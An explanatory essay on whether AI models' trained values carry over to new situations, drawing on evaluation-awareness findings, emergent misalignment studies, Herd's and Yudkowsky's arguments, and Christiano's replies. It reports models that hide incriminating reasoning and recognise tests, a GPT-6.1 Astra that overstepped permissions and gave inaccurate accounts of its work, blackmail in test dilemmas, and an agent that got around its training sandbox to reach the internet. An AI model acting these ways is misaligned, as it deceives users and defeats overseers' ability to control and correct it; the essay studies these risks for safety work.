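Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. A low score therefore can't count as proof that trained values carried over.

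Reading the model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, although the two did about equally well on most alignment tests. He concludes that if this trend continues, developers should assume that future models will always recognise when they are being evaluated.

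Random checks avoid much of this problem because they use real decisions, but they cover only situations that have already come up.

### Broadening the training set

Another way to rely less on generalisation is to train on more of the situations that matter. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd explains the idea with a network that learns to recognise forks. If it trains on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but falls between examples it has seen. A fork with six tines is outside the training range in one respect. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is outside it in several. Herd thinks that training a chatbot and hoping its values will carry over to running the world is like expecting the network to recognise the wooden fork.

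He proposes training on large numbers of generated scenarios about decisions such as these:

- A user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster.
- The model meets a strong argument that its real goal is different from the one its developers gave it.
- The model realises that it could influence people to run the world in a way most of them would prefer.

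Developers would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the length and setting of each scenario. Anthropic's results support this part of the proposal. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises where the tools were of no use, the model improved faster on the agent tests.

Herd sees a danger in the scenarios about goals. If most of a model's training rewards it for seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant, the model, if it reasons well, might notice the conflict and decide that it had been wrong about its goals.

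One commenter on his essay raises a more immediate objection, that Anthropic had already done something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model became more aware of evaluations. Herd replies that this is bad news and that more varied scenarios might help, though he isn't sure how much. Kutasov and colleagues later confirmed part of this account. Training on artificial dilemmas brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Because the model had trained on such dilemmas, the blackmail test could no longer show how it would behave in an unfamiliar one.

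Another reader asks which dimensions developers should broaden, since nobody knows how to describe the range of all possible texts. Covering a slightly larger range could also take far more data. If a situation has 100 independent dimensions, widening the range by 10% in each multiplies its volume by about 14,000. A network that has learned to recognize a fork by its tines and handle doesn't need examples throughout that volume. But a network might have learned to be honest only when someone can check, when its developers wanted it to be honest in every case, and Herd acknowledges that training could strengthen either tendency.

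A commenter also asks why developers who can generate good decisions for new situations don't just use the generator directly. Herd answers that training makes the result more efficient to use and harder for a clever model to ignore than an instruction. That is reasonable, but the trained model would also inherit any mistakes the generator made in strange situations.

### Learning the wrong goal

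The classic example of a goal that failed to carry over comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training, agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided obstacles skilfully, so their abilities had carried over without the intended goal.

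These agents learned only from the game. A language model already has the concept of a coin, but training would still have to make the coin its goal, rather than the right-hand end of the level.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training language models to write code with security holes also made them misaligned on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The examples were almost identical but implied a different intention.

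One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the kind of author who would write it. Someone who secretly plants security holes is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so the model takes on a broadly untrustworthy character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests a version of this by looking for the character in the model's internal signals before the harmful training:

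- After ordinary harmful training, the rate of broad misalignment was 27.7%.
- When the researchers removed certain signals throughout training, it was 0.0%.
- When they added the signals to a model without any harmful training, it rose to as much as 45.4%.

Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is uneven, and that a model's internal response to a question before the harmful training helps predict how badly the model will answer it afterwards.

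The explanation remains disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival accounts, one based on the intention that the data implies and the other on the training process. It also reports that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations based on internal signals for relying on subjective definitions.

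Emergent misalignment is usually a problem for developers, but it also supports the idea behind Anthropic's method. If a few bad examples can shift a model's whole character, a few good ones might too, and the advice to users seems to have had this effect. But developers don't choose what their data implies. Code that looks harmless to them might suggest to the model that its author is careless or dishonest. Repairs are also hard to verify. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, some only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

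### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model behaved more deceptively than the earlier model.

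The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Persisting and staying within permission are compatible on most tasks, but they conflict when the next step needs permission the agent doesn't have, and a model that learned persistence too well would continue anyway.

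That is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause. All three accounts rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* report and give no failure rates. Still, weeks earlier OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The next version was worse at this, so developers can't assume that a value will survive further training. OpenAI found the problem before release, so its tests can detect failures, even if passing them proves little.

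Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's evaluations had suggested the opposite, so respect for limits may have improved in some settings and weakened in others.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that success in today's conditions tells developers little about the conditions that matter most. His argument has four steps:

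1. Developers can't let a system cause a catastrophe and then correct it, so they have to train it where its mistakes are survivable.
2. The situations in which it could cause a catastrophe are very different. The system will be more capable, have options it never had in training, and perhaps know that nobody can stop it.
3. Training selects for good behaviour in the situations it covers. This doesn't guarantee a system that aims at what its developers wanted.
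4. So alignment has to carry over a large shift and work the first time, without feedback from the other side.

He supports the third step with the example of evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who care about many other things and use contraception. He also expects a trained network to have "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but lead to the wrong behaviour. He thinks a system that searches hard for good plans will tend to find these inputs.

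He thinks willingness to accept correction is especially unlikely to last. He compares it to believing that 51 is prime. A brilliant mind could conceivably hold on to this belief, but almost everything else it learned about arithmetic would count against it. He thinks that accepting correction similarly conflicts with most ways of pursuing a goal well, and that the conflict grows as a system gets better at reasoning.

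### Replies to the argument

Christiano answered much of this in an exchange with Yudkowsky in 2018. He disputed the first step, arguing that developers can look for catastrophic behaviour without allowing a catastrophe. They would use AI helpers to search for situations where the system would behave badly, and train it on whatever they found. He suggested devoting about half of the overseers' effort to this search. Once a system seemed safe, developers could stop changing it and search for much longer before using it.

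This requires situations that the system can't distinguish from real opportunities. If it can tell that a chance to escape is fake, training may teach it to behave well only when the chance is fake. The recent findings about test recognition make this reply weaker than it was in 2018.

He also doubts that the shift has to happen all at once, since developers would keep retraining the system on the unusual inputs it was producing. He agrees that retraining fails if the system's first serious error is to dismantle the process that would have corrected it.

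He responds to the third step by arguing that training only has to produce a system that never fails catastrophically, not one that reproduces people's wishes exactly. Such a system can stay well away from anything irreversible. He hopes that leaving this margin won't make tasks much harder, and that developers can train for it. Another participant objected that the margin might disappear in the most important tasks. For example, a system trying to prevent a nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate part of its job. Its errors might also all be in the same direction, so dividing the work into small decisions wouldn't make them cancel out.

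Herd's essay uses human behaviour to offer some support for Christiano. People can apply their existing goals to a new situation as soon as they understand it and can influence it. Herd adds that this seems true only of some people in some situations, and that many people have changed after gaining power.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the odds than their arguments suggest. Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods will keep working as systems grow, without much extra effort each time. He believed Yudkowsky put the chance below one in ten. Even if Christiano's estimate is right, developers would need another plan in case the methods stop working.

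An incident on 20 September 2026 fits parts of both views. Mint reports that an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. As Christiano would hope, developers caught the failure during training and could respond. But the training was less contained than they had intended, and two and a half hours might be too long to leave a more capable system running.

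### Evidence that would favour each side

Developers could learn more about whether trained values carry over by running comparisons in which the two sides expect different results.

| Comparison | Favours relying on trained values | Favours Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one kind of high-stakes decision out of training, then test on it | The model applies its principles there | It behaves well only on the kinds it trained on |
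| Compare tests with random checks of real decisions | Similar rates of misbehaviour | More misbehaviour in real use |
| Repeat the same training on more capable models | The gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases shrinks | The gap grows |
| Train an aligned model further on difficult tasks | It keeps its values | Its values weaken |

Anthropic's advice experiment is a favourable result of the first kind, and GPT-6.1 Astra may be an unfavourable result of the last kind. The third comparison matters most for Yudkowsky's argument, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about it.

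Good behaviour and bad behaviour aren't equally strong evidence about a model's values. Suppose a model with good values passes a test 99% of the time, while a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test passes 95% of the time. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is the second kind by five. A pass multiplies the odds that its values are good by only 1.04, and ten independent passes multiply them by about 1.5. If developers made the test convincing enough that the second model passed only half the time, ten passes would multiply the odds by more than 900. Developers would therefore learn far more from a few tests that a model can't recognise than from many that it can.
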